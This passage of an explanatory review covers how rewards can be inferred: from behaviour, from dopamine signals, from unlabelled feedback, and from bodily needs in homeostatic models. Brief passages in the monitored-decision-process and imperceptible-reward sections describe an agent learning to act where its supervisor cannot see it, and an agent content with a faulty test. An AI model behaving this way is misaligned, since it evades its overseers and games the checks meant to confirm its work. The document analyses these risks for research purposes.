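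The recovered reward can mislead the observer when applied elsewhere. If the lever begins to deliver water nine times out of ten, pressing is worth 9 under one of these reward functions and still 5 under the other. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one instead of the other does little damage. They proved that any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, can leave two previously indistinguishable reward functions at distance 1, the maximum. The same is true of a change in the discount factor in any environment where actions make a difference.

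Mistakes about the agent cause similar problems:

| What the observer gets wrong | Effect on the recovered reward |
|---|---|
| How random the agent's choices are | Only the scale changes, for the Boltzmann and entropy-regularised models |
| The discount factor | The error can reach 0.5 or more, even after a tiny mistake |
| The transition probabilities | The error can reach 0.5 or more, even after a tiny mistake |

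An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee of avoiding large errors if they are at all mistaken about how the agent chooses. These results show that inference will go badly wrong for some reward functions, but not that it will for most. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar limit in another of their theorems, on small errors in the observed policy, because its proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them.

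Still, the assumption about discounting is false for many animals. The standard models discount exponentially, but a hyperbola fitted the choices of the monkeys in Schultz's review, and Skalse and Abate cite similar evidence for humans. An observer can't learn both an agent's rewards and its way of choosing from behaviour alone, because a rat that loves water and chooses well behaves just like a rat that hates water and always picks the worst option. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some of the bad explanations are simple too.

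### Choosing among the candidates

When many reward functions fit the data, an observer can use outside knowledge to choose one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies this approach to rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because it can arise again at every step.

Shehab and colleagues' first assumption is that the reward function changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending each stretch of behaviour for as long as a single reward function can explain it, then starting a new one. They proved that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Their second assumption is that the reward at every step combines the same few features in varying proportions. Finding the smallest set of features exactly is hard,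 so they solve an easier approximation.

The first assumption would suit a rat that drinks until it is full and then loses interest in water, since a single change in reward would explain the whole session. If the rat's thirst faded gradually, the algorithm would still infer as few sudden changes as the behaviour allowed, and its answer would be wrong even though it fit the data perfectly. Such assumptions can pick out one reward function, but we need evidence beyond the behaviour to tell whether it is the rat's.

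### Evidence from the brain

The brain might supply some of that evidence. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose estimating rewards from prediction errors measured in the brain. Many dopamine neurons carry a signal close to the prediction error, and the error contains the reward as one of its terms:

error = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Surprisingly, this doesn't help much with an animal that has finished learning. Suppose we shape its reward with a potential Φ. Once the animal has learned the new rewards, the value of each state s is lower by Φ(s), and the error becomes

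[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[v(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [v(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

This is the same error as before. Recordings from a fully trained rat can't detect shaping any better than its behaviour can.

Recordings made during learning are more useful. A rat that expects nothing has values of 0, so its first errors equal its rewards. On its first trial, the errors at the lever press and the water would be −1 and 10 with the original rewards, and 7.1 and 0 with the shaped rewards. Recordings from that trial could therefore distinguish the two reward functions, which can't be told apart by observing lever-pressing alone, however long it continues.

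Brain data could also reveal rewards that an animal cannot pursue. If a rat enjoys rain, an unexpected shower should produce a positive prediction error, even though the rat's choices cannot affect the weather. The observer would need a theory of what the neurons encode instead of a theory of how the rat turns values into choices.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the rat expects nothing at first. A rat that finds the light rewarding and a rat born expecting water to follow the light would produce the same prediction errors from the first trial onwards, if the inborn expectations matched the potentials in the shaping example. We can safely dismiss the second possibility for a light in a cage, but not for a sweet taste. Evolution could have made sweetness either a reward in itself or an inborn prediction of the benefits of food, and prediction errors alone would not show which.

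A more basic limit is that the theorems all assume an agent that already has a reward function and acts on it, leaving open only which function it is. Even an observer who recovered the rat's rewards exactly would not know how the rat's brain came to treat those events as rewards. The rat also couldn't find its first rewards by applying the method to itself, because its behaviour would give no evidence of them until rewards had begun to guide it. It would need other evidence, such as feedback from its surroundings that isn't labelled as good or bad.

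## Reward inferred by the agent from unlabelled feedback

An agent that nobody rewards may still get reactions to what it does. When a prosthetic arm moves, its user's brain activity probably reflects whether the arm went where the user wanted, but the recording isn't labelled as approval or disapproval. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) studied when an agent could infer a *latent* reward from such feedback and learn from it. A latent reward exists, but the agent never sees it.

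Each round in their setting has four steps:

1. The agent observes a context x, such as brain signals from a user who wants to pick up a cup.
2. It chooses an action a from a fixed list of K actions.
3. The action earns a reward r of 1 or 0, which stays hidden.
4. The agent observes feedback y, such as the brain signals that follow the movement.

Actions have no effect on later rounds. The agent tries to learn a policy that earns as much of the hidden reward as possible. It only has to find out what counts as a reward, which depends on the user.

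The main assumption is that the context and the action affect feedback only through the reward. A user who fits this assumption reacts to every success in the same way, or with the same mix of reactions, and likewise to every failure.

### Learning what a gesture means

Suppose a device fetches things for someone who cannot speak. The user wants one of four objects at a time, each equally often, and looks at the one they want. The user raises a hand if the device brings that object and taps the table if it brings any other. A camera shows the device the user's eyes and hands, but at first the device has no information about what a glance means or which gesture means yes.

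The device has to learn a policy together with a *reward decoder*, a function ψ that turns feedback into a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the hidden reward. It can't just look for the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that counts both gestures as yes gives every policy full marks. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the decoded reward of a policy that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random:

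score = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

Here V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward under policy π. Let d₁ be the average decoded reward after a success and d₀ the average after a failure. Under the independence assumption these averages are the same for every policy, so

V(π, ψ) = V(π)d₁ + [1 − V(π)]d₀

where V(π) is the policy's true success rate. The score then simplifies to

score = [V(π) − V(π_bad)] × (d₁ − d₀)

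The agent can estimate the score from its data even though it can't observe anything on the right-hand side. If the decoder gives higher numbers to successes than to failures on average, better policies get higher scores. The decoder doesn't have to be very accurate, although a less accurate one requires more data.

| What the device brings | Gesture decoded as yes | Decoded reward | Decoded reward of random choice | Score |
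|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right object | Raised hand | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always a wrong object | Tap | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Anything | Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Reward or its opposite

In the second row of the table, the device interprets the feedback backwards, so it takes the tap for approval and tries to earn taps. Its score is positive because both factors in the formula are negative, and it would receive no feedback that revealed the error. The correct solution scores higher only because random choice fails more often than it succeeds.

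Xie and colleagues assume that the bad policy fails often enough for the correct solution to score higher than the opposite one. If the decoder and the best policy are perfect, the bad policy must succeed less than half the time. If the device had only two objects to choose from, random choice would succeed half the time, so both solutions would score 0.5 and no amount of data could separate them. If the user were happy with any three of the four objects, random choice would succeed 75 per cent of the time. The correct solution would then score 0.25 and the opposite one 0.75, so the device would learn to bring the one object the user didn't want.

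Xie and colleagues prove that, when the assumptions hold, the learned policy gets closer to the best one as the data grow, with a shortfall roughly proportional to 1/√n after n rounds. The proof applies only once the agent has enough data to rule out the opposite solution, so they start an agent that learns as it goes with a phase of purely random choices. This phase lasts about 2K²/η² rounds, apart from a factor for the number of candidate policies and decoders, where η is the margin by which the assumption holds. For the device with four objects, η is 0.5 and the formula gives 128 rounds. If random choice succeeded 40 per cent of the time instead of 25, η would fall to 0.2 and the formula would give 800. After this phase, the agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

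### Tests with handwritten digits

Xie and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to identify handwritten digits. After each guess, the agent saw an image of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, its policy identified 82.21 per cent of digits correctly. An agent that saw the actual reward for each guess reached 85.58 per cent, and one that learned from the correct labels reached 90.62 per cent. Hiding the reward lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, less than the variation between trials. However, this was a favourable test, because the feedback was designed to fit the independence assumption.

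An agent could also have solved this task by sorting the feedback images into two groups. Xie and colleagues built ten variants of the task in which sorting can't work. In each variant, one digit follows correct guesses, and the other nine follow wrong guesses at random. An agent that guesses at random is right a tenth of the time, so it sees every digit equally often in all ten variants. To find the digit that signals success, the agent must track which guesses, in which contexts, led to which feedback.

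### When feedback also reveals the action

People often react to an action itself as well as to whether it succeeds. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that uses a person's brain signals to guess which number they are imagining, then displays the guess. The brain's response combines the sight of the displayed number with the judgement that it is right or wrong.

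The original method can wrongly count an action's effect on the feedback as reward. If the device always displayed a 7, every recording would contain the brain's response to seeing a 7. A decoder that counted this response as reward would make the policy of always displaying a 7 look much better than random choice.

Xie and colleagues avoid this by analysing each action separately. For each action, the agent learns two predictors of the reward, one using the context and the other using the feedback. It looks for a pair whose predictions match when the context and feedback come from the same round, and differ when they come from different rounds. Among rounds with the same action, reward is the only link between context and feedback, so only predictions of the reward can match in this way.

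If both predictors are reversed, they still agree, so the agent still can't tell reward from its opposite. This problem now arises separately for each action. Xie and colleagues assume that, for each action, some policy is known to be mostly right or mostly wrong when it chooses that action. A policy that chooses at random meets this assumption if every action is wrong more often than it is right.

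They tested the method on 271 classification datasets, with feedback that contained both the action and the reward:

| Method | Average accuracy, all 271 datasets | Average accuracy, 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees the reward | 57.98% | 58.41% |
| New method | 35.74% | 50.11% |
| Always the same action | 25.28% | 22.57% |
| Original method | 15.65% | 11.91% |

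The original method did worse than ignoring the context. The new method came fairly close to matching the agent that saw the reward, but only on the large datasets. In simulated brain recordings of someone imagining a 7, 8 or 9, the new method identified the number 89.10 per cent of the time with 1 per cent noise and 64.25 per cent with 10 per cent noise. The original method stayed near 33 per cent, which is chance.

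Such methods fail if the feedback contains only the context and the action, because the agent would learn nothing new from it.

### When users signal in different ways

Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, studied recommender systems in which the same feedback, such as a click, can mean that one user likes an item and another dislikes it. They assume that each user reacts consistently and allow three levels of reward: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction.

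The agent tries to guess, from a user's reaction, which item the user saw. Suppose it shows ten pictures equally often, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being the one the user saw. If users are indifferent more than half the time, learning that a user was indifferent can at most double the probability of any picture. A reaction that raises the probability of one picture above 20 per cent therefore can't be indifference.

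A strong reaction could be delight or disgust. Maghakian and colleagues first tried only two levels of reward, treating every strong reaction as satisfaction. On data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, this version increased dislikes by about 34 per cent compared with the service's own hand-designed reward. They then added a "definitely negative" signal, which never appears when a user is satisfied and appears at least sometimes when a user is dissatisfied. In their simulation of Facebook news, they used the angry reaction as this signal. With three levels of reward and a definitely negative signal, dislikes on the image service were an estimated 7 per cent higher than with the hand-designed reward, with a confidence interval from 25 per cent lower to 27 per cent higher.

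This method had no theoretical guarantee, partly because a small error near its sharp cut-off could turn a reward of 0 into a reward of 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, replaced the cut-off with a gradual ramp and proved that regret grows as T^(2/3). They returned to two levels of reward. To rule out the opposite solution, they assumed that, in every context, the average action succeeds less than half the time and at least one action succeeds often enough.

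*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this to tasks with several steps and a hidden reward at the end, where regret grows as T^(3/4). In one test, the feedback equalled the reward in one context and its opposite in the other. After 40,000 episodes, the agent's average reward was close to 0.7, compared with 0.729 for the best possible policy. In a second test, on two-turn conversations about booking restaurants and films, the agent reached 0.95 out of 1.

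Noise in the feedback blurs the difference between reactions to success and to failure. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) look for a decoded reward that depends on the context and action and explains as much as possible of the link between these and the feedback. This worked better than the 2021 method in their tests with noisy feedback. However, swapping 0 and 1 in the decoded reward doesn't change any of the quantities they measure, so those quantities can't determine which value stands for reward.

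The other methods each rely on some outside knowledge to settle this:

| Method | What feedback may depend on besides reward | What rules out the opposite solution |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | Nothing | A policy known to fail often enough |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | The action | For each action, a policy known to be mostly right or mostly wrong when it chooses that action |
| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | The user | Indifference is common, and one signal is definitely negative |
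| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | The context | Most actions fail in every context, but at least one does well |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | The context and the final state | The same condition in each final state where the choice of action matters |

### Could one primitive signal settle it?

The "definitely negative" signal is much like a primitive signal, since its meaning is fixed before learning starts. It can also solve the problem of the device with only two objects. Suppose the device has a sensor wired to register a shove as bad, and the user sometimes shoves it after it brings the wrong object but never after the right one. The first time a shove accompanies a tap, the device can conclude that a tap means no and therefore that a raised hand means yes, which it could not have learned from any number of gestures alone.

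The shoves can be rare, because once the device has interpreted the gestures, it can learn from all of them, including those that follow failures the sensor missed. In this way, a few hard-wired signals could help an agent learn a much richer reward. For example, a puppy might learn what a growl means because a bite sometimes follows it.

But the device can conclude this from one shove only because the gestures mean the same thing for every user. If their meaning varied between users, it would need a shove from each user, or some way to recognise users who gesture alike. If the gestures were noisy, it would need several shoves. With Maghakian and colleagues' three levels of reward, the agent uses the negative signal to tell disgust from delight, but it can still detect strong reactions only because indifference is common.

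A signal that gives only the sign of a reward also doesn't determine its size. Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider final states in which every action has the same chance c of success. The agent can't infer c from feedback, because all actions produce the same mixture of reactions. Without knowing c, it can't tell whether such a state is worth reaching, so the designer has to supply c.

The most serious risk is that the decoder finds the wrong variable. If the user taps the table when surprised, and mistakes usually surprise the user, shoves will often accompany taps. The device would then learn to avoid surprising the user, and would treat a pleasant surprise as a failure. The primitive signal determines whether the decoded variable counts as positive or negative, but it can't guarantee that the variable is the reward.

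### When reward is visible only some of the time

Parisi and colleagues introduced *monitored Markov decision processes* in 2024 for agents that see their reward only some of the time. They added a *monitor* to the standard model of an agent and its environment. The monitor is a second process, with its own states and actions, that controls whether the agent sees the reward. When the reward is hidden, the agent receives the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable", instead of a number.

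*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, so the agent shouldn't treat a missing reward as zero. If a supervisor mostly gave penalties, an agent that made this mistake would learn to work where the supervisor couldn't see it.

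Unobserved rewards also differ from rare ones. In a game that gives points only at the end, the zeros along the way are real rewards of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to monitor its rewards, but incurs a penalty while monitoring is on. The sensible plan is to accept the penalty while learning which actions are good, then switch monitoring off and keep taking those actions.

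The agent needs a memory of past rewards to do this. Parisi and colleagues gave it a table of estimated rewards, which it uses when the real ones are hidden. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) argues for replacing the table with a learned function, so that the method can work in environments too complex for a table. This function is a reward model trained on the visible rewards. Because those rewards are already numbers, the agent never has to work out which of them are better. But if rewards are never observable, researchers in this area call the problem "hopeless". Xie and colleagues' agents can learn without ever seeing a reward only because they get other feedback that depends on it.

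### When the agent has to test for its reward

In Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent doesn't perceive its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, though this may have downsides. For example, a robot that has to keep a sealed tank sterile can open it and take a sample, but this risks contaminating the contents. The reward depends on whether the tank is sterile, even when the robot doesn't check.

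In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent either receives the reward as an input or can compute it from what it has observed. The robot can't do either, because the same observations can fit both a sterile tank and a contaminated one. Kosoy therefore replaces the usual reward function with an *instrumental reward function*. She defines it in two ways, proves that they are equivalent, and derives a bound on regret. In a reply included in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, she says it is important to understand how agents can have goals that depend on unobservable quantities. An agent that cared only about its test results, rather than about sterility, would be satisfied with a faulty test.

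### Reward as evidence about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell apply a similar idea to people in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They claim that people are uncertain about their own values and that the brain's reward signals are evidence about them. On this view, when Marge enjoys the frog legs, she learns from her pleasure that they were the kind of thing she values, but the pleasure doesn't make them valuable to her.

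This would explain why people sometimes disregard a reward. Someone who feels wonderful after taking a drug may conclude that the drug produced the feeling directly, so the feeling is not evidence of what they value, just as a thermometer next to a radiator is not evidence of the room's temperature. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no reason to discount a reward in this way, because its objective is to get as much reward as possible.

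An obvious objection is that evidence has to be evidence of something. A thermometer can be wrong because the air has a temperature independent of the reading, but it is unclear what fact about Marge her pleasure could indicate wrongly. If her values are just whatever she would conclude after enough experience of reward, then her way of interpreting reward partly determines what they are. The ambiguity between reward and its opposite also arises here. Someone who took pleasure as a sign that a thing was worthless could update their beliefs just as consistently as Marge, so a person can't learn from rewards alone to count pleasure in a thing's favour, and that assumption has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the way the brain is built.

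Wentworth and Lorell could reply that scientists also start with assumptions about their instruments and correct them as they go. But scientists can check one instrument against another, and it is hard to see what would provide such a check for values in general. Thirst is an easier case because the concentration of a rat's blood can be measured, so we can check whether the sweet taste of water is a good guide to whether a drink will restore it.

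## Reward as the reduction of bodily needs

A rat's body regulates its hydration towards a certain level, called the *setpoint*, and the rat will die if its hydration strays too far in either direction. Some theories of reward start from such needs, holding that water rewards a thirsty rat because it moves the rat's hydration back towards the setpoint.

### Hull's single drive

The psychologist Clark Hull developed the best-known early version, which dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. He argued that hunger, thirst and all other needs add to one general *drive*, and that animals respond more vigorously as it rises. In his theory, a fall in drive strengthens the link between the situation and what the animal has just done, making the animal more likely to do it again.

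If all needs feed one drive, one need should be able to replace another or add to it. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that early experiments supported this up to a point, beyond which the effects collapsed. Animals that had learned a response while hungry kept making it when they were thirsty instead, and extra thirst or even a mild foot shock could make them respond more.

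Hull's theory had other problems. Food infused into a vein lowers hunger, but animals won't work for it. People work for money, which satisfies no bodily need by itself. Animals also prepare for needs they don't yet have, sometimes by shifting a bodily state away from its setpoint. Later theorists added the anticipation of food as a source of motivation alongside hunger.

### Distance from the setpoint

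*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, by the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, revived Hull's idea by keeping the needs separate and adding a modern learning algorithm. The model represents the state of the body as a point H in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose, temperature or hydration. The setpoint H* is another point in this space. Drive is a measure of the distance between them:

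D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the level of the first variable, h₁* is its setpoint, and the numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

K can have several components, since a bowl of salty soup adds both water and sodium.

Suppose that only one variable, the level of nutrients, is away from its setpoint, which is 10. With n = 4 and m = 2, drive is then the squared distance from the setpoint. The same two units of food have very different rewards depending on where the rat starts:

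| Level before eating | Drive before | Level after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | +12 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | +4 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The formula also makes the rat cautious. At level 6, a certain two units of food are worth 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing is worth 8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin see this as one reason animals avoid risk, because one large deviation can kill an animal that would survive several small ones.

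A second need reduces the reward for satisfying the first. If the rat at level 6 is also 6 units short of water, the two units of food are worth about 3.2 instead of 12. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. If there were a single general drive, we would expect the opposite. However, the formula can't easily explain the early experiments in which thirst increased responding for food.

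### Why the reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoint as it can, with deviations in the near future counting for more. To see why, write D₀, D₁, D₂, … for the drive at successive steps. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of drives in the second bracket.

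Two routes from level 6 to level 10 show the effect of discounting. On the direct route, the rat eats two units at each step. On the other, it first lets its level fall to 4.

| Route | Rewards | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | 12, 4 | 15.6 | 16 |
| 6, 4, 6, 8, 10 | −20, 20, 12, 4 | 10.6 | 16 |

Without discounting, the rat has no reason to prefer the direct route, because the reward it gains by recovering from a deviation equals the reward it lost by deviating. It could starve itself nearly to death and lose nothing, provided that it recovered. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

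The proof requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1 and assumes that the path ends at the setpoint. The algebra also works for a path that never ends if drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the final term to zero. The animal must also estimate the bodily effects of outcomes without bias, which is a more demanding condition.

The reward closely resembles potential shaping with −D as the potential, but the shaping formula would multiply the second drive by γ. If the reward were D(H) − γD(H + K), both routes would earn exactly 16 at any discount factor, and the rat would have no reason to eat sooner.

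The model can also explain why an animal might temporarily move away from its setpoint. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Hull's theory can't explain this, because warming a body that is already at the right temperature increases drive. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learned to warm itself in advance because the small deviation prevented a larger one. Their model explains the value of money in a similar way, since a learner that forecasts future reward will value whatever leads to it.

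### Taste as a forecast of digestion

Since rehydration comes too late to teach a rat much about a lever, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain computes reward from an estimate of K, written K̂, which it gets from taste, smell and the feel of food in the mouth:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true K, but the reward arrives with the first mouthful. The brain therefore needs a model that predicts how a taste will change the body, and the drive formula turns that prediction into a reward. The model could be inherited or learned.

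Food that enters through a vein has no taste, so K̂ is zero and so is the reward. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes as though it will supply energy, even though it doesn't. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, who trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst faded. The second group did not switch, even though the yellow key would have relieved their thirst just as well.

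The gut does influence learning, despite the result of that experiment. Burton and Balleine describe studies in which rats became more willing to consume a taste after experimenters paired it with a nutrient delivered straight to the stomach or the blood. Other experiments have found that signals from the gut to dopamine neurons can sustain vigorous work for food. An estimate from taste may explain why the pecking animals ignored the tube, but the gut also seems to produce its own teaching signal.

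The model can explain why an animal drinks so much in sham drinking, where the water drains out before the gut absorbs it. The animal keeps drinking because it expects each mouthful to hydrate it and its body never gets closer to the setpoint. But in the model only absorbed water reduces thirst, so the model can't explain why sham drinking suppresses thirst for a while.

### Learning what salt does

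Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, made the estimate learnable. Rats normally avoid very salty water but drink it avidly when they are short of sodium. Sodium-deficient rats drink lithium chloride just as readily because it tastes like sodium, even though it doesn't reduce the deficit. They mostly ignore potassium chloride, which tastes different.

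In their model, K̂ for the salty taste starts at an innate value above zero. After each drink the agent corrects it:

K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

where ε is the learning rate and K is the actual change in the body's sodium. Duriez and colleagues tuned the model to one result from a ten-minute test with real rats, in which potassium made up only about a tenth of what the rats drank when sodium was also available. They then compared the agents' prediction errors with dopamine recordings from other experiments.

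The errors followed the same pattern as the recordings. Sodium and lithium produced a response in depleted agents but potassium did not, and the response to sodium was smaller in the last five of ten infusions than in the first five. The differences between model and data were not statistically significant, but each comparison used only five or six rats, and Duriez and colleagues had scaled both sets of responses to match at one point, so the test would have detected only a large mismatch.

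The model also makes predictions about learning, which nobody had tested when the paper came out. If agents can drink both sodium and lithium, their estimate of the salty taste's value settles at about half the true value for sodium, because both salts taste the same but only sodium reduces the body's need. If they can drink only lithium, the estimate falls almost to zero and they stop drinking.

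These agents have an easy task, though, because they find out what each drink did to their sodium level within the same 15-second trial. A real rat has to wait for its gut to process a drink, and may eat something else in the meantime. Experiments that gave rats nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart have found that rats can be very poor at working out which pellet had which effect.

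### Liking as a loan

In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Peter Dayan addresses the delay between eating food and benefiting from it. He argues that an animal has to assign a value to its food itself and does so at least twice, first with a quick estimate from taste and later with a better one from the gut.

Dayan uses this to explain the distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues draw between "liking" and "wanting". Liking is the pleasure of a taste, which experimenters measure in animals from movements of the face and mouth. Wanting is the motivation to pursue a food, and it depends on dopamine in a way that liking does not. Dayan treats liking as a form of potential shaping. The sweet taste acts as a provisional reward, based on an estimate of the food's value, and lasts only until signals from the gut indicate the actual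 value. A good estimate speeds up learning, while a bad one has no lasting effect on the value the animal learns.

Dayan simulated an animal that learned about three flavours:

| Flavour | Early estimate from taste | Later report from the gut | Value the animal learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly, ends highest |
| Sweet but not nutritious | 2 | 0 | Rises at once, then falls to 0 |
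| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

As far as Dayan knew, no one had run this experiment on real animals.

The agents in the sodium model would also give up on a sweet taste that was never followed by nutrients. They would do so because their estimate of the taste would fall, and so would the reward they got from it. In Dayan's simulation, the animal stops pursuing the taste even though it stays just as pleasant. The evidence he reviews favours some separation between pleasure and pursuit. When a flavour predicts nutrients in the gut, animals seek it out much more, but the pleasure they show on tasting it changes far less. Liking can still change, since sickness after a meal can make an animal dislike the taste.

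The two accounts also suggest different explanations of overeating. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a constant bonus T to the reward, whatever the state of the body. With a bonus of 8, the rat at level 10 in the worked example would get +4 from two units of food instead of −4, as if its setpoint had moved up to 12. In their simulation, the agent's internal state settled above the setpoint. The bonus is unrelated to bodily needs, so they explain overeating only by adding a reward from outside the theory. Dayan cites evidence that overconsumption depends less on the pleasure of the taste than on how the gut assesses the food.

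### When needs change

A rat may learn the value of a lever while thirsty and next see the lever when it is hungry. If the rat has stored only a single value, that value is now out of date, and under the standard algorithm the rat would have to press the lever and drink again to correct it.

Real rats can do better, because they can adjust to a bodily need they have never had before. In one series of experiments, rats learned that one lever signalled a pleasant sugar solution and another signalled extremely salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats went straight to the salt lever, before tasting any salt in the new state.

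Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and adds them up according to current needs:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

V₁(x) might be the amount of water a rat expects from situation x, and m₁ its current thirst. Suppose one lever has a water value of 7 and another has a food value of 5. A rat with a thirst of 1 and a hunger of 0.2 values them at 7 and 1. After a long drink, its thirst might be 0.1 and its hunger 1, making the values 0.7 and 5, so it would switch levers without learning anything new.

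If the brain works this way, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. Millidge and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and never found as many such neurons. Most neurons carried a mixture of the two signals, but their simulated network could still learn from such mixtures. They describe the evidence as preliminary because it came from one animal.

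Multiplying an outcome by the current need is simpler than computing the fall in drive, but it gives slightly different answers. Keramati and Gutkin show that it approximates their formula when outcomes are small. In the example with two units of food, the approximation gives rewards of 16, 8 and 0 at levels 6, 8 and 10, while the drive formula gives 12, 4 and −4. The approximation ranks the three outcomes correctly but doesn't penalize overshooting. An experimenter could test which version is more accurate by offering a slightly hungry animal increasingly large portions, since only the drive formula predicts that their value will eventually fall.

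Needs may also affect what an animal learns. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish chose a stimulus they had first encountered while hungry more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered while full. To explain such results, their model scales the prediction error by the animal's current need, so a full animal learns little about food. But need can't control learning completely, because the rats in the salt experiment learned about the salt lever before they had ever needed salt.

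### A simulated animal with two appetites

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, tested whether a reward based on bodily needs could teach a simulated animal both to move its legs and to balance its diet. The animal had four legs and eight joints, and lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying a different nutrient. It could sense its surroundings, its posture and its two nutrient levels, and it died if either level rose or fell too far. Its reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their setpoint, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for effort.

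The creature learned to walk, find food and balance its two nutrients. Yoshida and colleagues then gave it only food with the wrong mixture, so that it had to eat too much of one nutrient or too little of the other. Biologists have found three ways in which animals deal with this. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of each nutrient, and its only food contains twice as much red as blue:

| Strategy | When the animal stops eating | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
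|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | When its intake is as near as possible to the target | 12 | 6 |
| Equal distance | When the excess of red equals the shortage of blue | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| No interaction | When it has enough blue, however much red that takes | 20 | 10 |

The simulated creatures reproduced all three patterns with the same reward rule and differed only in their metabolism. Creatures that could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other followed the equal-distance pattern. Those whose bodies kept the red nutrient constant whatever they ate showed no interaction. Yoshida and colleagues also tested giving one nutrient more weight in the drive, up to 16 times that of the other, without changing the metabolism. This gradually moved the creatures from the closest-distance pattern towards no interaction.

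These results are good evidence that a reward computed from two internal numbers can organise complicated behaviour. They are weaker evidence about real animals, because Yoshida and colleagues chose each metabolism with the matching pattern in mind. The food also took effect at once, so the creature never needed to use taste to predict the effects of digestion. The designers also added penalties for tilting and effort that did not come from the creature's needs.

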